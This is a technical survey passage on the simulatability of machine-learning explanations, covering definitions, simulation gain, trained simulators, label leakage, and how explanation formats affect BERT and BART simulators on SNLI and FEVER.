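# Simulatability of model explanations: whether explanations help models or people predict a model's outputs

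## What simulatability is and how it is scored

Simulatability is the degree to which an observer can predict a machine-learning model's outputs. Interpretability researchers, who try to make such models understandable to people, use it mostly to evaluate explanations. They give an observer an explanation of a model's decision and check whether the observer predicts the model's outputs better with the explanation than without it. The observer can be a person, a second model trained for the purpose, or a prompted large language model.

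A common test case is natural language inference. A classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither holds. Suppose the premise is "A man in a red coat is playing a violin on the street", the hypothesis is "A musician is performing outdoors", and the classifier outputs entailment. The classifier is the task model, whose outputs need explaining. An explanation might list the words that most influenced the output, such as "violin", "musician", "street" and "outdoors", or it might be a sentence, such as "someone who plays a violin is a musician, and a street is outdoors". The simulator is the observer that receives the sentence pair, with or without the explanation, and has to predict the task model's label.

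### From reading a model to predicting it

Before this test existed, Lipton (2016) used the word "simulatable" in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* to describe a property of the model itself. A model is simulatable in his sense if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition would narrow it to a few orders of magnitude. He concluded that linear models and decision trees, which people commonly call interpretable, stop being simulatable once they grow large, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) set the limit for a person of normal cognition at a linear regression on two variables, or a decision tree of depth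 two with four leaves.

Every modern language model fails that standard, so researchers cannot use Lipton's definition to compare explanations of these models. Researchers who study small models still use the definition. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) calls a model simulatable if a human can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output.

A definition based on prediction appeared in the same year as Lipton's. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) called a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces this definition and the pilot study based on it in journal-club slides on the paper. The paper proposed summarising a large dataset with typical examples ("prototypes") and atypical ones ("criticisms").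 In the pilot study, participants saw pictures from six groups of animals, such as red fox and kit fox, and assigned a new picture to one of the groups. They got 87.5% right with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with a random sample of the same size, and 56% with the full set of images.

These figures are weak evidence because only four people took part and the standard deviations ranged from 20 to 41 percentage points. The participants also predicted the categories of an image collection, which is a different task from predicting a classifier's decisions. The study did provide two measures, the share of correct predictions and the time each prediction took.

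Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, made prediction a general test of explanations. They sorted evaluations into three classes by how close they come to real use: experts doing their actual work with the system, lay people doing a simplified task, and formal proxies that involve no people. Simulation is one of the simplified tasks. Ideally, they wrote, such a test depends only on the quality of the explanation, whether the explanation is the model itself or was produced afterwards for a black box. Lipton's reader, whose explanation is the entire model, is then one case of a simulator. Later work has often replaced the lay people with a model, which moves the test into the class of formal proxies.

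### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output on that input. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output. Counterfactual simulation now usually means one of the "related variants" they allowed for, in which the experimenter changes the input and the simulator predicts the task model's output on the changed version. In the violin example, if "on the street" became "in a concert hall", a simulator given the explanation "a street is outdoors" would expect the task model to stop outputting entailment.

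*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter example. A model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will infer that the model would also answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?", and the experimenter can check by asking it.

The simulator's information differs between the two tests. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the counterfactual version as two calls to the same predictor $P$, where $x$ is the original input, $y$ the task model's answer to it, $e$ the explanation and $x_{\rm cf}$ the changed input:

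$$\hat{y}_{\rm cf}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\rm cf}), \qquad \hat{y}_{\rm cf}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\rm cf})$$

The predictor sees the original answer $y$ both times. In forward simulation, the predictor has to predict $y$, so the experimenter must hide it, but an explanation of that decision may reveal it (label leakage).

Some experiments fit neither definition exactly. *ConSim* (2025) is a framework for testing explanations with people or language models as simulators. The simulator first studies a set of inputs with the task model's outputs and, optionally, explanations of those outputs. It then predicts the task model's outputs on new inputs, so the explanations help only if they convey something about the task model that applies to those inputs too.

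### Kinds of explanation

An input feature explanation picks out the most important parts of the input. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares three forms: single tokens (words or pieces of words), pairs of tokens, and pairs of text spans. Each pair combines one token or span from each half of the input. For the violin example, these could be "violin" alone, "violin" with "musician", or "playing a violin" with "a musician". Pairs suit this task because the label depends on how the two sentences relate, and readers given only a list of single words have to work out that relation themselves.

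The importance scores come from an attribution method, and three are common:

- A Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when the token joins a subset of the other tokens, with the average running over all such subsets.
- An attention weight is a number inside the model that sets how much one position in the text draws on another, and Sun and colleagues score a token by the weight between it and the first position in the sequence.
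- Integrated gradients add up how sensitive the output is to the token's embedding (the vector that represents it) along a path from a blank input to the real one.

Computing the exact Shapley value of one token in a 20-token input requires the model's output with and without that token for each of the 524,288 subsets of the other 19 tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore used an approximation and explained only 4,000 examples from each part of their datasets. They scored token pairs with two-token versions of the same three methods. For spans, they used a clustering algorithm to group tokens with strong scores between them, then scored each pair of spans from the token pairs inside it.

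A free-text explanation consists of ordinary sentences, written by a person or generated by a model. It can contain information that is not in the input, such as the fact that a street is outdoors in the violin example. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways of generating one. A "reasoning" model writes the explanation from the input alone, while a "rationalizing" model is also given a label and writes an explanation to support it.

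Fluent sentences like these may have no connection to the computation that produced the label, so the literature separates faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the task model's output, and plausible to the degree that it looks convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. Hase and colleagues show how a once-standard evaluation, which scored generated explanations by their similarity to human-written ones, can give a plausible explanation a higher score than a faithful one. If the correct label is A and the model predicts B, an explanation that argues for A will resemble the human text more closely than one that argues for B, and will score higher even though it defends a decision the model did not make.

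Researchers can check the faithfulness of input feature explanations more directly, without a simulator. Comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction changes when the experimenter removes the tokens that the explanation marks as important, and sufficiency measures whether it stays the same when only those tokens remain. Researchers disagree about how far simulatability agrees with faithfulness.

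### The task models and their errors

The language models BERT and BART are used repeatedly as task models in this literature. BERT is an encoder. It processes the whole input at once and turns every token into a vector that depends on all the other tokens, and a small classification layer then predicts the label. BART is an encoder-decoder. Its encoder works the same way, and its decoder produces output step by step from the encoder's vectors. Sun and colleagues used the base versions, with 12 encoder layers in BERT and 6 encoder plus 6 decoder layers in BART. Both are small by current standards. The choice was partly forced, because Shapley values take so much computation and the other two methods need access to the model's internals.

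They trained each model on two datasets. SNLI contains about 549,000 training pairs of premise and hypothesis. FEVER is a fact-checking collection that pairs a claim with a piece of evidence, under the same three labels. BERT reached an F1 score of 88.4 on the SNLI test set and 89.5 on FEVER, and BART reached 85.4 and 84.9. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

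All four models therefore make mistakes, so the simulator has to predict the task model's output, whether right or wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim specified this for forward simulation, where the simulator predicts the model's output "regardless of the true output". Suppose BERT had labelled the violin pair a contradiction because it gave too much weight to "red coat". A good explanation would lead the simulator to answer "contradiction" too. Scoring against the true label would mark that answer wrong, and would reward explanations that help the simulator solve the task but give it no information about BERT.

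### The simulation gain

A simulator can predict a high share of a model's outputs correctly without any explanation. If a task model is right on 88 inputs in 100, a simulator that ignores the model and solves the task perfectly will match it on those 88 and fail on the 12 where the model unexpectedly gets the answer wrong. Measured baselines are similarly high. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), simulators trained to imitate BERT without seeing any explanation reach an F1 of 84.7 on SNLI and 80.0 on FEVER.

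Simulators can score well without explanations even when easy cases give them no advantage. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced their test inputs so that the task model was wrong on half of them, which means a perfect solver of the task would score only 50%. Language models that saw only a task description and the class names still scored above 70% on several datasets. A score that high requires matching at least 40% of the task model's errors, which the language models presumably did because the same inputs mislead both.

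The remedy is to subtract. The simulation gain is the simulator's score with the explanation minus its score without it. In the notation of Hase and colleagues, with $\hat{y}_i$ for the task model's output on input $x_i$ and $\hat{e}_i$ for the explanation:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big)$$

Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the task model's output from the information to the right of the bar, and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues calculate the same difference using F1 scores.

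Suppose a simulator predicts the task model's output correctly on 800 of 1,000 inputs without explanations and on 850 with them. The gain is 85% minus 80%, or 5 percentage points. Relative to the 200 errors the simulator made without explanations, this is a 25% reduction. An improvement from 500 correct to 550 would also be a gain of 5 points, but it would reduce errors by only 10%. A high baseline also limits the possible gain, since a simulator that starts at 80% can improve by at most 20 points.

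The gain is also a net figure. Each input contributes +1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. A rise from 800 to 850 correct predictions could mean 50 corrections and no new mistakes, or 120 corrections and 70 new mistakes. In the second case, the explanations mislead the simulator fairly often, and the estimate is less precise, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points, compared with 1.4 in the first.

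Published gains tend to be of this size. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that, on SNLI, marking input span pairs chosen by integrated gradients raises the BERT simulator's score from 84.7 to 88.9. This 4.2-point gain closes a little over a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Marking span pairs chosen by attention weights adds 2.0 points.

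## Training a model to stand in for the human observer

Measuring a simulation gain of 2 to 4 points takes thousands of predictions, which are expensive to collect from people. Researchers therefore often train a second model as the simulator. The usual procedure is:

1. Train the task model, for example BERT on SNLI, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Run it on further inputs and record its outputs. These outputs become the labels that the simulators have to learn.
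3. Produce an explanation of each output with the method under evaluation.
4. Train two simulators on the same inputs and labels, one with the explanations and one without.
5. Run both simulators on held-out inputs and calculate the simulation gain.

The inputs in step 2 should preferably be ones the task model was not trained on. A classifier makes few mistakes on its own training data, so its outputs there mostly match the true labels. Sun and colleagues split the task model's test set into training, development and test portions for the simulators, which had the same architecture as the task model. They also gave every simulator the same number of distinct explanation tokens, because span pairs could otherwise have scored higher simply by providing more tokens.

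The experiments below date from 2020 to 2023 and used BERT and other small models. Larger language models can be prompted to act as simulators without further training, but they raise different problems.

### Whether the simulator sees explanations at test time

Step 5 leaves open whether the simulator trained with explanations also receives them for the held-out inputs. Sun and colleagues do supply them. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, withhold them, so that both simulators see only the bare input at test time. If $T$ is the task model, $s_0$ the simulator trained without explanations and $s_E$ the one trained with them, the two gains are:

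$$\text{test-time design:}\quad \Pr[s_E(x,e)=T(x)]-\Pr[s_0(x)=T(x)]$$

$$\text{train-time design:}\quad \Pr[s_E(x)=T(x)]-\Pr[s_0(x)=T(x)]$$

The test-time gain measures whether an explanation of a decision helps to predict that same decision, while the train-time gain measures whether explanations of past decisions help to predict future ones. Pruthi and colleagues compare the second case to applicants who study a university's earlier admission decisions. The applicants should be able to predict the next round better if the committee gave its reasons for each decision. A reason such as "we received far too many applications" would not help them, because it applies to every rejected candidate.

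They chose the train-time design to avoid label leakage. Suppose an explanation method for film reviews always highlights the first 10% of the words when the task model outputs "positive" and the next 10% when it outputs "negative". A simulator that sees these highlights at test time can predict every output from their position alone, without learning anything about the task model. The choice of words can therefore encode the answer even when every word comes from the input. Sun and colleagues' argument is incomplete for this reason, since they claim that their own explanations are safe from leakage because input feature explanations contain no information beyond the input.

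The code is useless when explanations are withheld at test time, because the simulator has no highlights to decode. Pruthi and colleagues tried this code on BERT simulators trained on 2,000 reviews. Accuracy was 92.6% for simulators trained without explanations and 88.3% for those trained with them.

Even when explanations are withheld at test time, a simulator could score 100% by copying the task model from an "explanation" that listed all the model's weights. Pruthi and colleagues therefore accept only explanations in a form that people can understand, such as highlighted words, and test them on simulators with several architectures.

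### How a simulator learns from explanations it will not see again

If a simulator receives only the input at test time, its training inputs must also leave out the explanation so that the format stays the same. The explanation has to influence training in some other way. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) distinguishes three roles an explanation can play in training: an input that the model receives alongside the example, a target that the model must produce, or a prior that favours some settings of the model's weights over others before the labels are taken into account.

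Pruthi and colleagues tried the second and third roles. Their version of a prior is attention regularisation. The simulator has its own attention weights over the words of the input, and the training loss includes a penalty for differences between those weights and the explanation:

$$L = -\log p(\hat{y}\mid x) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{exp}}\,\|\,\alpha_{\text{sim}})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the task model's output and $\alpha_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's attention. The distribution $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$ is uniform over the highlighted words and close to zero on the others. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The simulator learns to use the words that the explanation highlights, and it can apply what it learned to inputs that have no explanation.

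In multi-task training, the explanation is a target. The simulator learns to predict the task model's output and also, for each word, whether the explanation marks it:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\log p(\hat{y}_i\mid x_i;\theta)+\log p(e_i\mid x_i;\theta,\phi)\big]$$

Both predictions use the same BERT weights $\theta$, and only the part that marks words uses $\phi$. If the explanation identifies features that matter for the output, learning to mark them should improve the shared weights. The simulator should gain nothing from an explanation that carries no information about the output.

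To check that simulators can learn from explanations in these ways, Pruthi and colleagues first used film reviews that people had labelled and highlighted. With 600 reviews, attention regularisation raised BERT's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while multi-task training made almost no difference. With 1,200 reviews, attention regularisation raised accuracy by 2.9 points and multi-task training by 1.4. They then removed human highlights at random, and accuracy under attention regularisation fell as more were removed (correlation −0.72). The training methods are therefore sensitive to explanation quality, at least when it is measured crudely by how many of the right words remain highlighted.

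### Gains for each explanation method

In the main experiment, the task model was a BERT classifier that judged whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative, with 93.5% accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven attribution methods, keeping the top 10% of words from each. Besides attention and integrated gradients, these were:

- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the input
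- gradient norm and gradient × input, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word at the original input only
- DeepLIFT, which compares the model's internal activity with that on a blank reference input
- layer conductance, which applies the idea of integrated gradients to units inside the network

The table gives the gain in percentage points over a simulator trained without explanations, calculated from the simulators' accuracies. BiLSTM is an older, weaker type of network than BERT and comes in versions with and without attention.

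| Explanation | BERT, attention regularisation, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM with attention, attention regularisation, 2,000 reviews | BERT, multi-task, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM without attention, multi-task, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy with no explanation* | *92.6%* | *82.1%* | *93.6%* | *71.1%* |
| Random words | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +4.7 |
| Position code | −4.3 | −9.7 | −0.2 | +6.3 |
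| LIME | 0.0 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +6.0 |
| Gradient norm | −0.2 | +1.8 | +0.7 | +6.2 |
| Gradient × input | −0.4 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +5.9 |
| DeepLIFT | +0.8 | +1.4 | −1.6 | +3.7 |
| Layer conductance | +0.9 | +3.4 | +0.5 | +8.4 |
| Integrated gradients | +1.0 | +3.4 | +0.9 | +7.7 |
| Attention | +2.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 | +7.0 |

Attention, integrated gradients and layer conductance do best overall. Attention explanations lead for BERT under multi-task training and help the BiLSTM that has no attention mechanism, so their benefit isn't limited to simulators that learn through their own attention, where it might be expected.

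The last column needs more caution. Pruthi and colleagues report attention's 7-point gain there as the largest benefit from attention explanations, but random words produced a gain of 4.7 points and the position code 6.3. For this simulator, marking words seems to help almost regardless of which words are marked. The effect shrinks with more data. At 8,000 reviews, random words add 1.3 points and the position code adds 0.6. A gain over random explanations of the same length is therefore more informative than a gain over no explanation, and by that measure attention adds 2.3 points in the last column.

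The benefit of the better methods also depends on the amount of training data. Pruthi and colleagues ran a second test on question answering, with explanations that linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage. The explanations added 7.9 F1 points with 250 training examples, 2.9 with 4,000 and nothing with 16,000. Given enough of the task model's outputs, a simulator can learn without explanations what it would otherwise learn from them. Training on explanations therefore reduces the number of examples a simulator needs, and the size of a gain is hard to interpret without knowing how many examples were used.

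The ranking of methods varies less than the gains. Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement averaged 0.52 across all combinations of simulator and training method, and 0.95 when they varied only settings such as the learning rate and layer size of one kind of simulator. Agreement with rankings by comprehensiveness and sufficiency was lower, at 0.39. LIME ranked first on both tests but near the bottom for the BERT-base simulator under attention regularisation.

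### What the comparison with people shows

Sun and colleagues justify their trained simulators by citing Pruthi and colleagues as showing that such a model can approximate human understanding. They also refer to an "established positive correlation" between simulatability and how useful people judge explanations to be. Pruthi and colleagues ran one experiment with human simulators, but it supports neither claim.

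Thirty crowdworkers, split into three groups, each saw 60 film reviews. Forty of the reviews had highlights explaining the task model's output, and each person then had to predict its output on the other 20, which had no highlights. The highlights came from attention for one group and from LIME for another, and were random for the third. The task model was wrong on half of the reviews used, so that people could not succeed just by judging the reviews correctly. Average accuracy was 69% with attention, 68% with LIME and 75% with random highlights.

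None of these differences was statistically significant. The smallest p-value was 0.14, for random against attention. For a 6-point difference, that implies a standard error of about 4 points, so the study was unlikely to detect an advantage as large as the trained simulators showed. It gives no evidence that people and trained simulators agree about attention, and it cannot show that they disagree. It also had no group without highlights, so it did not measure a simulation gain for people.

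Pruthi and colleagues concluded that explanations "do not *definitively* help crowdworkers" to simulate text classifiers, and they advised checking explanations with their intended users wherever possible. They established agreement only among trained simulators. Hase and colleagues separately compared their own leakage-adjusted score with people, and that comparison has to be judged on its own evidence.

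### Explanations optimised for the simulator

If a simulation gain measures the quality of an explanation, one can search for explanations that maximise the gain. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) did this with the train-time design in *Learning to Scaffold*. They note that earlier attempts to optimise explanations for a simulator that sees them at test time sometimes produced codes, such as highlighting only punctuation to signal the label. Withholding the explanations at test time removes the reward for such codes.

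Their method, SMaT, solves two optimisation problems, one inside the other. With $\theta$ for the simulator's weights and $\phi$ for the adjustable settings of the explanation method:

$$\theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(s_\theta(x),T(x))+\beta\,L_{\text{expl}}(E_s(x),E_\phi(x))\big]$$

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(s_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x),T(x))\big]$$

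The first line trains the simulator to match the task model's outputs and to make its own explanations $E_s$ match the task model's explanations $E_\phi$, with $\beta$ setting the weight of the second goal. The second line adjusts the explanation method so that a simulator trained this way predicts better on separate inputs without explanations. Solving this exactly would require retraining the simulator after every small change to $\phi$. Fernandes and colleagues instead alternate single steps. They update the simulator, calculate how a change in the explanations would have altered the result of that update, and adjust $\phi$ to improve that result, leaving the task model unchanged.

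The task model is a transformer whose attention heads work in parallel, each producing its own attention pattern over the input. The explanation is a weighted mixture of these patterns. SMaT learns the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

On IMDb reviews, where the task model was a small ELECTRA model (a relative of BERT), simulators trained on 1,000 examples without explanations reached 83.4%. Explanations that averaged all 48 attention heads equally raised this to 85.7%, and the learned mixture of heads raised it to 92.6%. The learned mixture had a smaller lead over averaging only the last layer's heads, with 92.8% against 91.5% at 2,000 examples. On image classification, it beat ordinary attention by about half a point with smaller training sets and matched it with the largest.

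The results also depend on technical choices that have little to do with explanation quality. In a third task, predicting the scores a model gives to machine translations, the learned mixture raised the correlation between simulator and task model from 0.77 to 0.86. When Fernandes and colleagues replaced the function that converts $\phi$ into head weights with the more common softmax, which never sets a weight to zero, the correlation fell to 0.74, below that of the simulator with no explanations.

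The measured effect of integrated gradients also depends on the experimental setup. Pruthi and colleagues found a gain of 1.0 point for BERT with 2,000 IMDb reviews. On the same dataset, Fernandes and colleagues found a loss of 0.6 points with 2,000 reviews and 1.7 points with 1,000. The two studies used different models, but Fernandes and colleagues suspect the results differed because they used the full distribution of importance scores, while Pruthi and colleagues kept only the top 10% of words. If so, whether a method helps or hurts can depend on how an experimenter prepares its scores.

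Fernandes and colleagues found that the optimised explanations look more like human explanations, but they did not show that these explanations teach people anything. On film reviews, the optimised explanations matched human highlights better than equally weighted attention did (0.73 against 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance). For images, three volunteers ranked them first among four kinds of explanation, based on how close each was to the way they would explain a similar decision. This ranking measures plausibility, and the volunteers did not predict any of the task model's outputs.

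### When explanations help as input

In the test-time design, the explanation is an input, so the simulator has to learn how to use it. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, separated the effect of explanations during training from their effect at test time. Their models, T5-base and BART-base, predicted the correct answers in each dataset and not another model's outputs, and the explanations were sentences written by people. Strictly speaking, then, they measured help with a task and not simulation, but the training procedure is the same. These are T5's accuracies, in per cent, on two sets of commonsense multiple-choice questions:

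| Explanations in training | Explanations at test time | CoS-E v1.0 | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68 | 57 |
| No | Yes | 66 | 68 |
| Yes | No | 63 | 36 |
| Yes | Yes | 90 | 99 |

The 36% on ECQA is compatible with the gains from the train-time design because the two setups used explanations differently. T5 received explanations as input during training and came to depend on them. The simulators of Pruthi and colleagues also trained with explanations, but never as input, so they lost nothing when tested without them.

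The same figure shows why step 4 needs two separately trained simulators. On ECQA, the gain from explanations is 42 points over a model trained without them, but it would appear to be 63 points if the baseline were the model trained with explanations and then tested without them.

Giving explanations only at test time is no better. On e-SNLI, which is SNLI with human-written explanations, T5's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 67.6% when it received explanations without having trained on them, but rose to 98.1% when it had. Yao and colleagues call the first change the "Simulatability score" and propose a measure, TREU, that adds the two changes together. TREU ranks five datasets in the same order for T5 and BART, while the Simulatability score swaps the last two. This is weak evidence for TREU, because the Simulatability scores of those two datasets were only 1.4 points apart on BART.

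An accuracy of 99% does not prove that the explanations are good. The people who wrote them were explaining the correct answer, and in ECQA they gave reasons for or against every option, so a model may only need to find which option the text supports. T5 reached about 98% with a tenth of the training data, some 760 questions, and barely improved with more. This suggests that it learned to read the answer off the explanation rather than learning about the subject. Yao and colleagues also concluded that training taught the model to rely on the explanations but did not teach it the knowledge in them.

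Hase and Bansal had avoided this problem by never giving a model the explanation of the example it was predicting. Their system selects the explanations of training examples that seem most relevant to the new input and appends them to it. Like Yao and colleagues, they measured accuracy on the true labels. On e-SNLI, retrieved explanations raised a RoBERTa model's accuracy (RoBERTa is an improved BERT) from 91.1% to 91.4%, well within the margin of error. Accuracy also showed no significant gain on two other datasets, in which the model had to identify the relation between two things named in a sentence. T5's larger gain of 7 points on e-SNLI suggests that much of the benefit came from having the explanation of the example being predicted, although the two studies used different models.

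Hase and Bansal built an artificial task to find out when retrieved explanations can help. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one particular number appears more often than another. Two code numbers at the start of the sequence determine which pair to compare, and the explanation gives the meaning of the first code. With 500 different codes and only 10 training examples for each, RoBERTa scored below 65% without explanations and above 98% with retrieved ones. Without explanations, it reached only 87% even with ten times as many training examples. When the task used just a few codes, RoBERTa learned the rule from the examples without explanations.

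From these experiments they drew six conditions. The explanation has to give the model relevant information that it could not easily infer from the input alone. The other five concern whether the system can learn to find and use it:

- A feature of the input must link it to the right explanations. When Hase and Bansal removed the first code number, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
- Explanations of some examples must be relevant to others.
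- The model must be able to learn how to interpret the explanations.
- The classifier must already work reasonably well before the retrieval system starts to train.
- The retrieval system must already work reasonably well before the classifier starts to train.

The condition about interpretation also matters when the simulator receives the explanation of the example itself. In one version of the task, Hase and Bansal appended only the two numbers that determined the label, which a person would see as a clear hint. RoBERTa scored only about 75%, which it could do without knowing which pair counted. With the full explanation, which included both candidate pairs, it scored above 99%. Hase and Bansal point out that only a separator token distinguished the two added numbers from the rest of the sequence, so the model had little indication that they specified what to count.

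## Appending text or inserting symbols: what each format does to BERT and BART

In Hase and Bansal's artificial task, RoBERTa gained little from a correct hint because only a separator indicated how to use the hint. Any simulator that receives explanations at test time has a similar problem, since the experimenter must choose a format for adding them to the input. Sun and colleagues tried two formats on BERT and BART. The format affected the size of the gains and, for BERT, often which kind of explanation ranked first.

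### The two formats

Symbol insertion leaves the wording of the premise and hypothesis unchanged and puts angle brackets around the important tokens or spans, each with a rank mark. Single tokens get ranks in order of importance. The two members of a pair share a rank so that the simulator can match them.

Text insertion appends the important tokens or spans to the end of the input, starting with the most important. A comma joins the two members of a pair, and semicolons separate one token or pair from the next.

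Sun and colleagues state these rules without a worked example, so the table applies them to the violin pair with invented importance rankings. Digits mark the ranks, and slashes separate the premise, the hypothesis and the appended list.

| Explanation | Symbol insertion | Text insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | `A man in a red coat is playing a <violin> 1 on the <street> 3 / A <musician> 2 is performing <outdoors> 4` | `A man in a red coat is playing a violin on the street / A musician is performing outdoors / violin; musician; street; outdoors` |
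| Token pairs | `A man in a red coat is playing a <violin> 1 on the <street> 2 / A <musician> 1 is performing <outdoors> 2` | `A man in a red coat is playing a violin on the street / A musician is performing outdoors / violin, musician; street, outdoors` |
| Span pair | `A man in a red coat is <playing a violin> 1 on the street / A <musician> 1 is performing outdoors` | `A man in a red coat is playing a violin on the street / A musician is performing outdoors / playing a violin, musician` |

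The single tokens and the token pairs in this example contain the same four words. Under text insertion, the words also come in the same order, and only the commas show that "violin" goes with "musician". Under symbol insertion, the only difference is that the ranks run 1, 1, 2, 2 instead of 1 to 4. A person who knows the convention sees the pairing at once, but a simulator has to learn from its training examples what a comma or a repeated digit means.

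Inserted symbols make a word's position easier to recover than appended text does, because the brackets mark the word within its sentence. A word in an appended list could refer to any of its occurrences. This matters for fact-checking, where claim and evidence often share words. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses a FEVER example in which "Rodney" appears in both. If an appended list of single tokens contains "Rodney", the simulator cannot tell which occurrence mattered.

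### Matching the number of tokens

To give every simulator the same number of explanation tokens, Sun and colleagues took the top-ranked span pair for each input and counted its tokens, which would be four in the violin example. They then took as many single tokens, and as many token pairs, as they needed to reach the same number. If $T_E(x)$ is the set of input tokens that appear in an explanation of type $E$, the condition is:

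$$|T_{\text{single tokens}}(x)| = |T_{\text{token pairs}}(x)| = |T_{\text{span pair}}(x)|$$

The match cannot always be exact, because each new token pair adds two tokens unless it shares one with an earlier pair. It also ignores the brackets, rank marks and punctuation, which the simulator has to process too. Suppose each of these counts as one token and no token appears in two pairs. An explanation with $n$ tokens then lengthens the input as follows:

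| Explanation | Added by symbol insertion | Added by text insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens or token pairs | $3n$ | $2n-1$ |
| One span pair | $6$ | $n+1$ |

Symbol insertion marks a span pair with only two sets of brackets and two rank marks, however long the spans are. With ten explanation tokens, it adds 6 tokens for a span pair and 30 for single tokens. Text insertion adds 11 for a span pair and 19 for single tokens.

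Sun and colleagues used the symbol results for their main comparison, arguing that this format avoids repeating the input and making it much longer. By the count above, inserting symbols gives a shorter input than appending text only for span pairs of more than five tokens, and always gives a longer one for single tokens and token pairs. The main comparison therefore used the format in which span pairs need much less markup than the other explanations, which may account for some of their advantage.

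### The gains in each format

Sun and colleagues explained 4,000 instances per dataset from the task models' test sets. They drew the simulators' training, development and test data from these same test sets, so the three splits together held at most 4,000 explained inputs per dataset.

Without explanations, BERT simulators predicted BERT's outputs with an F1 of 84.7 on SNLI and 80.0 on FEVER, and BART simulators predicted BART's outputs with an F1 of 79.9 on SNLI and 73.4 on FEVER. The table shows the simulation gain over these baselines in F1 points.

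| Dataset and attribution method | Explanation | BERT, symbols | BERT, text | BART, symbols | BART, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Shapley | Span pair | 3.2 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| | Token pairs | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| | Single tokens | 2.7 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| SNLI, attention | Span pair | 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| | Token pairs | 0.6 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| | Single tokens | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
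| SNLI, integrated gradients | Span pair | 4.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| | Token pairs | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| | Single tokens | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| FEVER, Shapley | Span pair | 3.8 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| | Token pairs | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| | Single tokens | 3.9 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| FEVER, attention | Span pair | 5.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| | Token pairs | 3.9 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| | Single tokens | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
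| FEVER, integrated gradients | Span pair | 5.1 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| | Token pairs | 4.3 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| | Single tokens | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The 72 gains range from 0.3 to 8.3 points. The attribution method can matter more than the format. When BART simulators received bracketed span pairs on FEVER, the gain was 7.2 points with Shapley values and 1.8 with integrated gradients.

Sun and colleagues write that integrated gradients consistently work best for span pairs. Their results support this for BERT, where integrated gradients lead in three of the four comparisons and trail attention by 0.1 points in the other. For BART, integrated gradients come last in all four.

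### Text against symbols

Sun and colleagues write that text insertion "consistently outperforms" symbol insertion for BERT models, and that the opposite holds for BART. The claim also appears in the thesis, which reprints the paper with its scientific content unchanged.

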